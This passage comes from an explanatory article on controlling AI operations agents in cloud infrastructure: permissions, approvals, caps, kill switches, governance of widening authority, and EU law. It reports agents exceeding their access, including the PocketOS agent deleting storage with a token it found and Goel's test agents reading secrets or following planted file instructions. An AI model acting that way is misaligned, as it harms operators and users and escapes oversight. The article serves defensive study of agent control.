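AWS itself would also block some of these requests. Its ready-made policy grants almost no access to the identity service, so AWS would reject an attempt to change a permissions boundary or pass a role even if the agent's software let the request through. AWS would not block deletions unless the customer writes a role without permission to delete.

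Takayama didn't test the refusals, but his agent's blocked attempt to restore a firewall rule (in AWS terms, a security-group rule) shows how AWS's list of supported actions can delay a repair. In a real outage at night, the agent would have sped up the diagnosis, but customers would still have waited for an engineer to wake up and make the repair.

AWS may have left the operation out because a wrong firewall rule can expose a database to the internet. It does support adding a route, even though a wrong route can misdirect traffic. AWS maintains the list of supported operations, so customers can't add to it even if they accept the risk.

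### Azure's borrowed authority and locks

When Azure SRE Agent lacks a permission, it can ask to borrow an administrator's, even when working autonomously. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that the administrator must use a work or school account. The button is labeled "Grant permissions" instead of the usual "Approve action", which gives the administrator some warning that this request is different.

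In a deep investigation, one such agreement can cover many commands. Microsoft encrypts and stores the administrator's token, then reuses it for every operation in that investigation but not for other tasks. The agent returns to its own identity when the investigation ends. An AWS operator approves one specific write, whereas an Azure administrator may be authorizing steps that the agent hasn't chosen yet. The Azure administrator is interrupted less often, but has to trust the rest of the investigation as well as the command on the screen.

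An agent acting for a user of the database company Snowflake normally inherits all of that user's permissions, which may include changing production databases. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes a limit that an administrator can place on what the agent can do in such sessions. The limit can only remove permissions, so a mistake in it might stall the agent but can't give it more access than the user has.

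Azure customers can also put a read-only management lock on a resource. Microsoft says its agent can't modify a resource locked this way, whatever the agent's permissions or run mode. These locks suit backup stores, which rarely need reconfiguring, better than web servers, where an engineer would have to remove the lock before planned work and remember to put it back. An identity with permission to remove locks can still remove one and then change the resource.

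The agent's software also blocks all "delete" and "remove" commands and every command for Key Vault, the Azure service that stores customers' passwords and keys. Blocking commands by name can miss destructive actions with other names, such as the edit that destroyed and rebuilt a virtual machine in Yang and colleagues' test.

| | AWS directed actions | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of permission to make changes | A second role that the customer registers | The agent's own identity, or an administrator's |
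| When a person must approve | Before every write | Before writes in Review mode, and before the agent borrows authority |
| What one approval can cover | One operation | A whole investigation, if the agent has borrowed authority |
| Deletions | Refused | Refused |
| Changes to permissions | No boundary changes or role-passing | Can assign roles, if the identity it uses may do so |

### Limiting the damage of a change that gets through

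Some bad changes will pass every check because they look just like good ones. Several other controls reduce what those changes cost.

With **delayed deletion**, a provider takes a resource out of use at once but keeps its data for a fixed period. Railway now does this for disks deleted through its older API request as well as through its website. This protects customers who have never thought about it, and it works whichever token the agent uses. However, an agent with the database password could still erase every record on the disk without deleting the disk itself, so the delay would not apply.

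**Backups under another identity.** The shop can keep its backups in a second cloud account. A program there copies the live database, and no identity in the live account can delete or overwrite the copies. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test but still depend on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the recovery path. For instance, if the shop put the backup account's password in the secrets store that its pipeline can read, an agent could again reach the backups through the pipeline.

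**Caps on rate and number of targets.** *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair Microsoft Azure's network under limits on how often they can act and how many devices they can affect at once. Before each action, the system works out which services and customers a mistake would harm. It also checks that there is enough spare equipment and that no other repair under way would make things worse. If the possible damage is too great, it blocks the action and calls an engineer.

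An agent that changes one service every five seconds can put a wrong setting on all 40 of the shop's services before anyone steps in. If the shop allows only one change every five minutes, a colleague who stops the agent after ten minutes will find two services changed. But under the same limit, an urgent fix would take more than three hours to reach the last service.

A limit on how many targets an agent can affect has to apply both within each request and across requests. A limit on servers per request would have contained Google's disk-wiping failure. An agent that sent 40 requests for one server each would get past that limit, but an hourly limit on servers would stop it.

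**Staged rollout.** The shop could apply the setting to one service, then to four more, then to the other 35, with a check after the first two stages. Suppose each check has an 80% chance of catching a bad change. The change then stops at one service 80% of the time and at five services 16% of the time, and it reaches all 40 only 4% of the time. On average it affects

0.8 × 1 + 0.16 × 5 + 0.04 × 40 = 3.2 services

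instead of 40. This assumes that the second check can catch what the first one missed. If both only test whether customers can place orders, neither will notice that the agent has shortened how long the shop keeps its order records.

Delta Air Lines built a stop control that can block traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold, MarketBeat reports. Blocking traffic at a gateway doesn't necessarily cancel credentials the agent already holds or jobs already in a queue. To stop the agent completely, the operator must also clear those jobs and make the provider reject the credentials.

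Even then, some requests will get through. Parkinson and colleagues note that revocation takes time to spread because systems may rely on a stored copy of a token, and that requests already in progress will finish. If revocation takes a minute, an agent that changes one service every five seconds will change 12 more. The five-minute cap limits it to one.

An agent may also keep working on a job because nobody has told it that another agent has taken over. Jarmak's remedy is to give the job a higher number each time a new agent takes it over, and to have the target system reject any change that carries an old number. Such a check on DynamoDB's directory would probably have rejected the outdated plan that took the service down in October 2025.

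### Which limits would have helped Kiro's and PocketOS's engineers

The public account of the Cost Explorer outage is thin, so its column in this table is partly guesswork.

| Control | Cost Explorer | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the task only | Would have prevented the deletion | Would have prevented the deletion |
| Credential that expires within an hour | Probably no difference, since the agent used an engineer's current access | Would have prevented it if the token had expired before the agent found it |
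| Refusal of deletions | Might have missed a rebuild that started with an edit | Would have worked only if Railway enforced it |
| Delayed deletion | Might have shortened the outage | Crane could have undone it |
| Backups under another identity | Probably no difference | Crane could have restored recent data |
| Cap on targets | Probably no difference | No difference, because one request did the damage |
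| Stop control | Unclear | No difference, because the deletion took nine seconds |

Narrower permissions would have prevented both incidents, but only if someone had known beforehand which permissions were excessive. Crane says he didn't know his token could delete storage. The delay and the separate backups would have helped him anyway, so they are a good place for a small company to start. Caps and stop controls would have done little in either case. They are better suited to a mistake that repeats across many targets, such as Google's.

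### What the 2026 studies measured

Goel, of Microsoft, ran the clearest experiment on simple technical limits. He gave a basic agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, five tools for reading files, writing files, running commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. He ran each of four risky situations ten times without a limit and ten times with one. He counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reading a secret.

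| Situation | Control | Unsafe runs without control | Unsafe runs with control | Successful runs, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs only file tools, but the agent can also run commands | A shorter list of allowed tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 and 6 |
| A file contains planted instructions | A content filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
| The agent's environment contains secrets | Removing the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
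| A pipeline script sends secrets out | A policy check | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |

The zeros are not very surprising, because Goel matched each control to the problem he had set up. An agent can't misuse a tool that is no longer on its list. He couldn't have known in advance whether the agent would still finish its work, and it mostly did. With only ten runs, though, the drop from seven successes to six could easily be due to chance, and a control with no failures in ten runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

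The filter did worst, since planted instructions can be hard to distinguish from ordinary text in a file. Its modest improvement may be due to chance, because a gap as large as nine against five would occur in about one experiment in seven even if the filter had no effect. The filter also added more than 3,200 seconds of running time because the agent kept retrying, while the policy check saved about 200 seconds by reducing exploratory calls. Goel describes the experiment as an illustration and doesn't claim that his rates apply to real deployments.

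Malik's paper describes a real deployment on a cloud network that serves millions of customers. One agent sorts incidents, another plans the repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result, watches for the problem to return and can trigger a rollback. Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood kinds of incident without a person and takes minutes instead of hours. It acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and customers noticed none of these. No action affected more than the system had predicted.

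These impressive results come from an engineer at the company that runs the system. He gives rates without the number of incidents, so readers can't work out how high the true failure rate could still be. The paper also doesn't separate the effects of the caps, the checks and the rollbacks, so another company can't tell which it needs most. Malik says people still have to handle rare and new kinds of failure.

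Parkinson and colleagues offer a proposal, which they call elastic least privilege, with a simulated example and no test on real agents. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can ask for more, up to a maximum that its owner has set. Each extra permission is a lease that expires. It also costs the agent something for every minute it holds it:

cost per minute = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

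Here *w* is the power of each extra permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the agent is to a dangerous combination of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data, and changing or sending things outside. With one of these, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system never grants an agent all three.

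The agent's permissions draw on a budget that refills over time, and it loses all its extra permissions if the budget runs out. In the simulated example, an agent has to fix software in a public code repository (a store for a project's code). It has already read public comments, which count as untrusted. Read access uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access lets the agent change something public, so the rate rises to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12, or 14 after a small increase for the repeated request. The agent reads for six minutes, writes for six more and then gives up both permissions, using 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units in total. Asking for both at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

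Parkinson's team doesn't know whether a language model would take these prices into account, but the budget limits the agent even if the model ignores them. With the example's settings, a full budget of 600 units that refills at 5 a minute allows the agent to use at most 900 units in an hour, unless the owner adds more. That is enough to hold write access to at most five repositories for the whole hour. But a wrong write takes only a second, and the paper acknowledges that the budget limits exposure, not harm.

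The guarantee also assumes that every permission the agent uses comes from the system that charges for it, which Parkinson and colleagues call their most demanding assumption. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file, so the budget wouldn't have counted it. A company that wanted to try the scheme would first have to find all the stray credentials its agents can read, and doing that would make the agents safer even if the pricing didn't work.

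### Where technical limits fail

Technical limits depend on rules that are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's article says that its sample gateway allows changes from 09:00 to 17:00 UTC, but the code uses New York time, which in winter makes the window 14:00 to 22:00 UTC. An agent could therefore change production at 21:00 UTC, four hours after the article says the window closes. The sample also recognises destructive plans by the ending of the file's name, so a plan that destroys a server would pass if its file name had a different ending. The runner applies whatever is in a certain folder, without using the plan whose fingerprint the policy program checked. InfoQ acknowledges that the sample doesn't link the two.

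In December 2026, AWS previewed a service called Greenlight that looks for such errors. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) explains that the service blocks every tool and network destination that a team hasn't allowed. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures and records, and Greenlight uses mathematical logic to find rules that conflict or that let an agent reach something off limits. Before a team accepts a new rule, it can see which of the agent's past actions the rule would have blocked.

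This kind of proof covers every case in the model, including those that nobody thought to test. If some sequence of actions breaks a rule, the service shows that sequence. But in Computertrends' Czech report *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Bice of AWS says that the proof applies only to the rules and the system the customer has described. If a team writes the wrong time zone into a rule, Greenlight can prove that the agent will follow the rule even though the permitted hours are wrong. Drafting rules from an agent's past behaviour has a similar weakness, because if the agent has always read more than it should, the rules may let it continue.

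Actions that are harmless one at a time can also add up to something harmful. Amazon gives the example of a rule that blocks any refund over $1,000. An agent that misunderstood a complaint could follow the rule and still issue 50 refunds of $900, costing the company $45,000. A limit on the daily total would fix this case, but only if someone thought to add it. Parkinson's scheme is designed to catch one important combination by keeping a record of what an agent has read, even after the agent gives up access. This also gets in the way of legitimate work. A programmer who wants an agent to move private code into a public project would need an exception from the owner.

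Rollback, backups and revocation can't recover data that an agent has sent outside the company, so the only effective limits are those that apply before the agent reads or sends anything. One is AWS's scheme of passing on the employee's identity. For AWS's document stores, however, the filter runs in the application, and AWS recommends separate stores where a company needs stricter isolation. Companies can also keep sensitive data out of what agents read. AWS warned in June that DevOps Agent doesn't remove personal information from its summaries, and told customers to remove it from their logs before storing them.

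Finally, the control system can itself become the most powerful system in the company. In November, AWS previewed a "credential broker" that keeps a customer's credentials for outside services such as Snowflake, Salesforce and Microsoft Azure. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, a Japanese report, explains that an agent using OAuth receives only a short-lived token with the permissions of the user it acts for. That is much better than leaving passwords in files, as PocketOS did. However, once the user has approved access, the broker renews the token in the background, so the agent's access can last far longer than any one token. The broker also keeps the credentials for every connected system in one place, as Drift's token store did.

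The default role in Amazon's AgentCore, a platform for running agents, was so broad that someone who obtained one agent's credentials could reach other agents in the same account and region, according to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*.

A company can reduce the danger by splitting the gateway into a program that checks requests without holding any credentials and a separate runner that holds the credentials and carries out approved requests. Using separate gateways for payments and internal tools would keep a fault in one from affecting the other. Engineers also need a way to work when a gateway is down. This emergency route will have broad permissions, so the company should keep the credentials for it where no agent can read them.

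These limits do not protect against a bad edit to the rules that set them. An engineer who adds one line to the gateway's policy to get a stalled repair moving can widen the authority of every agent that goes through the gateway.

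## Who may widen an agent's authority

A company needs to decide in advance who may edit a gateway's rules, because an engineer with that access can widen an agent's authority in a minute. It also needs to decide who may give an agent a broader role, a new connection, or permission to act without approval. Otherwise, whoever is on call when the agent gets stuck will make these decisions.

### Five decisions to assign

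At the online shop, the operations team runs the agent and wants it to do more. The shop should name a person for each of five decisions, and at least two of those people should work outside the operations team.

The first is the agent's owner, who is responsible for its purpose and permissions and decides when to retire it. If the owner leaves, the organization should suspend the agent until it has a new owner, because nobody else is likely to notice when it has permissions it no longer needs.

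The person responsible for a system should decide whether an agent gets access to it. For example, the head of payments should decide whether an agent can access the payment service, even if the operations team owns the agent. A cloud administrator makes the technical change but shouldn't also make the decision, since an administrator can usually grant any permission.

While the agent works, the engineer on call approves individual actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States advise in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that the people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, and never leave that decision to the agent. Otherwise, an agent that mistook a deletion for routine work would skip the approval step for it.

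Any engineer on call should be able to stop the agent without asking first. OpenAI points out that ending a task and revoking the agent's access are separate operations, so these engineers need the means to do both.

Finally, someone has to answer for harm. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that company policies define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. OpenAI holds that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. If a supplier runs the agent's platform, OpenAI says the supplier is responsible for keeping customers separate from one another and protecting the credentials it stores, while the customer is responsible for choosing which data and authority to hand over. This division suits OpenAI, which is a supplier, but it is also reasonable, because only the customer knows what its systems are for. Within the company that deploys the agent, one executive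 should answer for harm, preferably one whose budget covers both outages and engineers' time.

An organization can let any one person narrow an agent's authority at any time but require two people to approve widening it, at least one of them from outside the team that wants the change.

### Why the team that gains speed shouldn't decide alone

Suppose that letting the agent act without approval saves the operations team $3,000 a month in night-time call-outs. It also adds a 2% chance each month of an outage that costs the shop $250,000. The operations team would bear $10,000 of that in overtime, and sales, customer service and the payments team would bear the rest.

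The operations team's expected cost is 2% of $10,000, or $200 a month, so it comes out $2,800 ahead. The shop's expected cost is 2% of $250,000, or $5,000 a month, so the shop loses $2,000. The team can be careful and honest and still recommend the change, because most of the cost doesn't appear in its own figures. The recommendation will probably look right for a while, too, since the chance of a year without such an outage is 0.98^12, or about 78%.

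*Back to the Future*, by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes similar pressure across whole companies. Leaders want to show a return on their AI spending, and teams under that pressure put features ahead of security. Individuals have quickly got used to giving agents their own logins. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that gets broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". The company checks the agent's permissions only when it first deploys it, and other agents later trust its output.

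An independent approver has the opposite bias, toward refusing. She will get the blame for an outage she allowed, but probably not for one that lasted an hour longer because she refused a request. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to a US government consultation, warns that companies without mature frameworks may either hold back out of caution or press on until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction.

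The shop can reduce this bias by giving the approver a deadline, say five working days, and by recording how much downtime engineers spent waiting for approvals. If she refuses a request, the operations team can appeal to the executive who pays for both kinds of loss. The team should still make the case for wider authority and supply the evidence, since it knows the agent best.

### A request to restart services unattended

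The shop's operations team asks for permission to "let the agent restart production services without approval". The approver sends the request back because it doesn't define "restart" or name the services.

The second version of the request defines the action class as stopping one running copy of a program and starting the same version with the same settings. It excludes rebuilding a machine, changing a setting and adding servers.

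It also narrows the scope to 22 of the shop's 40 services. These keep no data of their own, and each runs in at least two copies, so one can serve customers while the other restarts. The team leaves out databases, logins and payments, where an interruption could charge a customer twice. The role lists the 22 services by name, so it won't automatically cover services built later.

The agent may restart one copy at a time, and each service at most twice an hour. If a copy fails to come back, the agent must stop and page an engineer. Without these limits, it might spend all night restarting every service that depends on a broken database. With them, the worst it can do in an hour is restart all 22 services twice. At a minute per restart, that would take 44 minutes, and no more than one service would be short of a copy at any time.

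The evidence should depend on how often the shop can accept a mistake. The team expects about 150 restarts a month, and the approver will tolerate one harmful restart a month, a rate of about 0.67%. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes

*n* = 3 × expected actions per month / tolerated failures per month = 3 × 150 / 1 = 450

supervised restarts without a harmful one. At five a day, that takes about 90 days. If the approver would accept two harmful restarts a month, 225 would be enough.

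Engineers who have stopped reading requests could approve 450 restarts without learning much about the agent. So for every tenth restart, an engineer should write down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's. Those 45 cases alone can't establish the 0.67% rate, because even a perfect result would only rule out rates above about 6.4%. But frequent disagreements would show that the other approvals are weak evidence that the agent is reliable. On a test system, the team should also create faults that a restart won't fix, and confirm that the agent leaves the service alone and calls someone.

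The approver here is an engineering manager from the payments team. She understands the systems and depends on several of the 22 services, but she isn't on the operations team's on-call rota, so widening the agent's authority wouldn't spare her any night-time calls.

| Term | What the shop writes down |
|---|---|
| Action class | Restart one copy of a program, with the same version and settings |
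| Scope | 22 named services that keep no data and run in two or more copies |
| Limits | One copy at a time; each service at most twice an hour |
| Evidence | 450 supervised restarts without a harmful one; 45 blind diagnoses; tests where restarting is wrong |
| Owner | The operations team's lead |
| Approver | An engineering manager in payments |
| Expiry | 90 days after the grant starts |
| What revokes it | A harmful restart, an action outside the scope, a new model, a monitoring failure, or the owner's departure without a successor |

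The grant should end automatically after 90 days, so that the agent loses the extra authority if everyone forgets about it. When the grant expires or the shop revokes it, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The team has to take night-time calls again, but it still gets the agent's diagnoses. Any engineer on call can revoke the grant, but only the approver and the owner together can restore it.

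This request conflicts with the strictest reading of official advice. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and list "system resets" among the actions that need a human checkpoint. Restarting one of two identical copies is probably safe enough for a shop to treat as low-risk, but restarting a database, or a system that a hospital depends on, is not. If the approver doesn't consider restarting the 22 services low-risk, she should refuse the request however good the agent's record is.

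### A new decision for each kind of action

Two months later, the team asks to let the agent roll back software releases as well. The agent has a good record with restarts, but a rollback can fail in ways that a restart can't. For example, if the newer version has changed the layout of a database, the older version may be unable to read it. Permission to roll back releases therefore needs its own scope, trial and expiry date.

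Connecting an agent to a new system also needs approval, even if the agent will do nothing new there. Connecting the shop's agent to the deployment pipeline could let it change 40 services instead of 16 if the pipeline can read the secrets store. The approver can't tell this from the connection's name, so she needs to see the results of a search of the permissions map with the new connection added.

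OpenAI warns that an update may give an existing read-only connector the ability to write, or to send data somewhere new. It recommends blocking the new functions until the responsible person has reviewed them. For the same reason, the shop's grant should list the operations the agent may perform rather than allow whatever the supplier's product supports.

Small changes don't need the full procedure, because an approver who had to run a 90-day trial for every addition would soon start approving requests without reading them. If the shop builds a 23rd service of the same kind, the person responsible for that service can add it to the list.

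### Inventories and combined reach

A company can't review agents it doesn't know about. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory that includes pilot projects and records each agent's owner, its purpose, the systems and data it can access, and the actions it can take. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend regularly comparing the inventory with the agents that are actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Refusing access is a much stronger check than comparing, because if a team forgets to list its agent, the agent won't work.

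An inventory with one line per agent may not show what several agents can do together. At the shop, the old monitoring agent could read logs and write tickets but couldn't change any of the 40 services. Suppose somebody sets up the deployment agent to act on those tickets automatically. The monitoring agent can now cause changes to 12 services by writing a wrong ticket, although its permissions haven't changed. The inventory should record which agents act on another agent's output, and the permissions map should include an arrow for each link.

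The shop can then calculate combined reach by starting the search from several identities at once, such as all agents that use the same model or all agents from the same supplier. The result shows how much one faulty update could affect, which reviewing each agent alone wouldn't reveal.

### Removing permissions

An agent that gains one unneeded permission a month, as in the earlier example, has 12 after a year. If every new permission expires after 90 days unless someone renews it, and nobody renews the unneeded ones, the agent will hold only about three of them at any time.

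Expiry works less well for permissions that an agent needs rarely but urgently, such as reading backup settings after a failure. The shop can put those in a separate role that an engineer switches on during an incident, and test the role every few months. Before deleting any other permission, the team can block it for two weeks. If something breaks, they can unblock the permission in a minute, which makes people less afraid of removing too much.

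### Near misses and practice in manual recovery

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains two definitions from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (US agencies began calling AI "super intelligence" after an executive order in September.) In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

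A company that runs operations agents needs a broader definition of a near miss, because an agent can stay within its limits and still nearly cause an outage. If an agent proposes restarting the wrong service and an engineer happens to notice, the company should count that as a near miss. The review should establish what prevented the harm. If the agent's role blocked the request, the control worked as designed, but if an engineer happened to spot it, the company was lucky and should narrow the agent's permissions or add a check.

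People may stop reporting near misses if the team loses its agent after every report. After a near miss, the organization should therefore suspend only the kind of action involved and promise to decide within a few days whether to restore it. It should still revoke the grant immediately if the agent performs a harmful restart or acts outside its scope.

Engineers also need to practise working without the agent. OpenAI recommends response drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one in which the agent tries to send out sensitive data. The shop could add a quarterly exercise in which four engineers spend half a day restoring a database from backup and restarting services by hand, with the agent switched off. That takes eight engineer-days a year. If they can't restore the shop's main services within an agreed time, the approver shouldn't renew the agent's authority over those services,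 because the shop would have no good alternative if the agent failed.

After a real incident, operators will face strong pressure to switch the agent back on. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three agencies advise that, before anyone starts or resumes the agents, operators confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and that senior leaders be satisfied with the risk.

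### Amazon's peer-review rule

After the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon had blamed the outage on human error, a role with broader permissions than expected, and peer review applies the two-person idea to that kind of error. Amazon's short description doesn't specify whether a colleague reviews each grant of access or each change made with it, and the number of reviews would grow very differently in the two cases.

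If colleagues review grants, the number of reviews depends on how many roles people request, so one review could cover thousands of an agent's changes. A review might also have prevented the outage, but only if the reviewer had checked what the role allowed. A colleague who confirmed only that the engineer needed access to Cost Explorer would have approved the request.

If colleagues review every change an agent makes, their workload grows with the number of changes. Reviewing 1,000 changes a month at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or roughly one full-time engineer. At 10,000 changes, the company needs ten engineers. A single engineer would have only about a minute per change, and approval fatigue would make the reviews less useful still.

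The reviewer's independence also matters. A colleague on the same on-call rota gains as much from a faster agent as the person asking for wider authority. Peer review catches slips such as a wrong account name, but it is less likely to catch risks that the whole team is too willing to accept.

A company with many changes could instead have someone independent review each grant of authority, let software check every change, and reserve careful human review for irreversible changes. Engineers could examine a random sample of the rest. If 2% of changes are wrong and engineers check 50 a month, the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one bad change in a given month, and about a 95% chance over three months. The engineers would still have to recognise it.

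Amazon hasn't published figures on whether its rule reduced incidents. The retail outages in March 2026 don't show whether it did, because they occurred in a different part of the company.

### What the official and industry guidance recommends

Most organisations that advise on agents agree that an agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and that people should approve its most consequential actions. They differ on how far an agent's authority should be allowed to grow and how much to rely on human approval.

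The six cyber security agencies are the most restrictive. Their guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced on 1 May, accepts "graduated autonomy", in which a company slowly gives an agent more independence. But the agencies want companies to keep evaluating the agent and to take access back after failures. They also say that agents must not change their own privileges. OpenAI is more willing to expand an agent's capabilities as evidence builds up, though it wants companies to first document credible failures and confirm that monitoring and recovery still work.

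NIST's work is more about identity than about who should approve wider authority for an agent. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, and its cyber security centre, the NCCoE, runs a related project. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project aims to trace each action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority. That would show who delegated the authority, but not whether that person should have been allowed to.

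*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which NIST published in October, sets out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for human involvement as the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. In August, it had warned that relying too heavily on people to approve requests leads to "consent fatigue". In mid-November, the NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", so companies don't yet have a finished guide.

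The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists human governance and accountability among its principles for agents, and wants companies to be able to verify where an agent, its model and its tools came from. In its 2026 list of risks for agents, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws, recommends setting fixed caps on the damage an agent can do and checking every sensitive tool call against a written rule. These measures limit what an agent does with its authority, but a company would still need someone to decide when to raise the caps.

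An international meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes in Singapore in May 2026 came closest to assigning the decision to widen an agent's authority. Its participants drew up ten principles and divided the work among those who build agents, those who deploy them and cloud providers. Under these principles, the deployer sets the conditions for giving an agent more autonomy or taking it away, and any increase must be based on the agent's record. The participants also concluded that governance of these changes in autonomy has fallen behind.

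None of this guidance is legally binding. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also suit deployers. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the practices leave the victims of such agents exposed. The guidance doesn't specify how many successful actions justify widening an agent's authority, so a company has to set its own threshold, as the shop did with its 450 restarts.

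### What EU law requires

European Union law requires certain organisations to follow some of these practices. Two of the three main laws apply whether a person, a script or an AI agent makes the change.

| Law | Who it covers | Duties that bear on an agent's authority | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (a cyber security directive) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and cloud computing | Managers approve and oversee security measures, including access control, backups and supplier security; organisations report significant incidents | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
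| DORA (the Digital Operational Resilience Act) | Banks, insurers and other financial companies; critical technology suppliers | Financial companies control access and changes, test their resilience and manage suppliers; EU authorities oversee critical suppliers | In application since 17 January 2025 |
| AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI | Providers build in logging and human oversight; deployers assign competent people to oversee the system | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

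Under NIS2, managers can be held liable if their organisation breaks the rules on security measures. After a significant incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. For cloud providers and some other digital suppliers, an EU regulation adds detailed requirements, including least privilege, separation of duties and regular reviews of access rights. Many member states were late in writing NIS2 into national law, so the exact duties and penalties depend on the country.

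DORA comes closest to requiring an independent approver. Its technical standards, in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, require most financial companies to keep the people who approve a change independent of those who request and implement it. Companies must also review access rights at least once a year, and every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. A bank that adopted the shop's procedure would therefore be meeting a legal duty, and its operations team couldn't save time by approving its own agent's changes.

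In November 2025, EU financial supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers under DORA, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations to them. A bank that uses a supplier's agent is still fully responsible for meeting its own duties.

The AI Act's high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. This may well include an agent that controls a safety system in a power grid, but almost certainly not one that restarts a shop's web servers. A deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

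Under the original AI Act, the duties for critical infrastructure were to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. An amending law moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). NIS2 and DORA already apply, so a company that waits for the AI Act before controlling its agents' access may be breaking the law now.

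### Evidence and costs

None of the guidance above includes measurements of how much these practices reduce incidents involving agents. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that respondents to a US government consultation widely agreed that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting, though this is informed opinion rather than a test result. There is better, though still indirect, evidence for removing permissions. Dunagan's team calculated that practical changes would remove nearly all the dangerous starting points in one network, but didn't measure how many incidents this would prevent.

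In *Accelerate* (2018), a book based on surveys of software professionals, Forsgren, Humble and Kim found that teams which needed an outside manager or board to approve their changes delivered software more slowly and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process, performed better overall. These are correlations, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to require outside approval.

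The book's findings are a good argument against sending every agent action to an outside board, but a weaker one against independent approval of requests for wider authority. The book studied people's changes to software, and an outsider who sees hundreds of those has little time to understand each one, whereas an approver who considers four requests a year can examine them properly.

Even so, the trial's drawbacks are easy to see. If each of the shop's 450 supervised restarts waits ten minutes for an engineer, the trial adds 75 hours during which some service is running badly. It also wakes engineers for restarts that the agent would probably have handled correctly. The benefit is preventing an outage that might not have happened anyway, so a manager who skips the trial will usually seem to have made the right choice.

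People may also work around controls that slow them down. OpenAI warns that friction can push users towards tools with less oversight. An engineer who waits three weeks for an answer may run the agent under her own login, which gives it more access than she requested and keeps it out of the inventory. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents until a secure method is just as easy. The shop can reduce this risk with a one-page request form, a ready-made role for common tasks, and an approver who answers within the five days.
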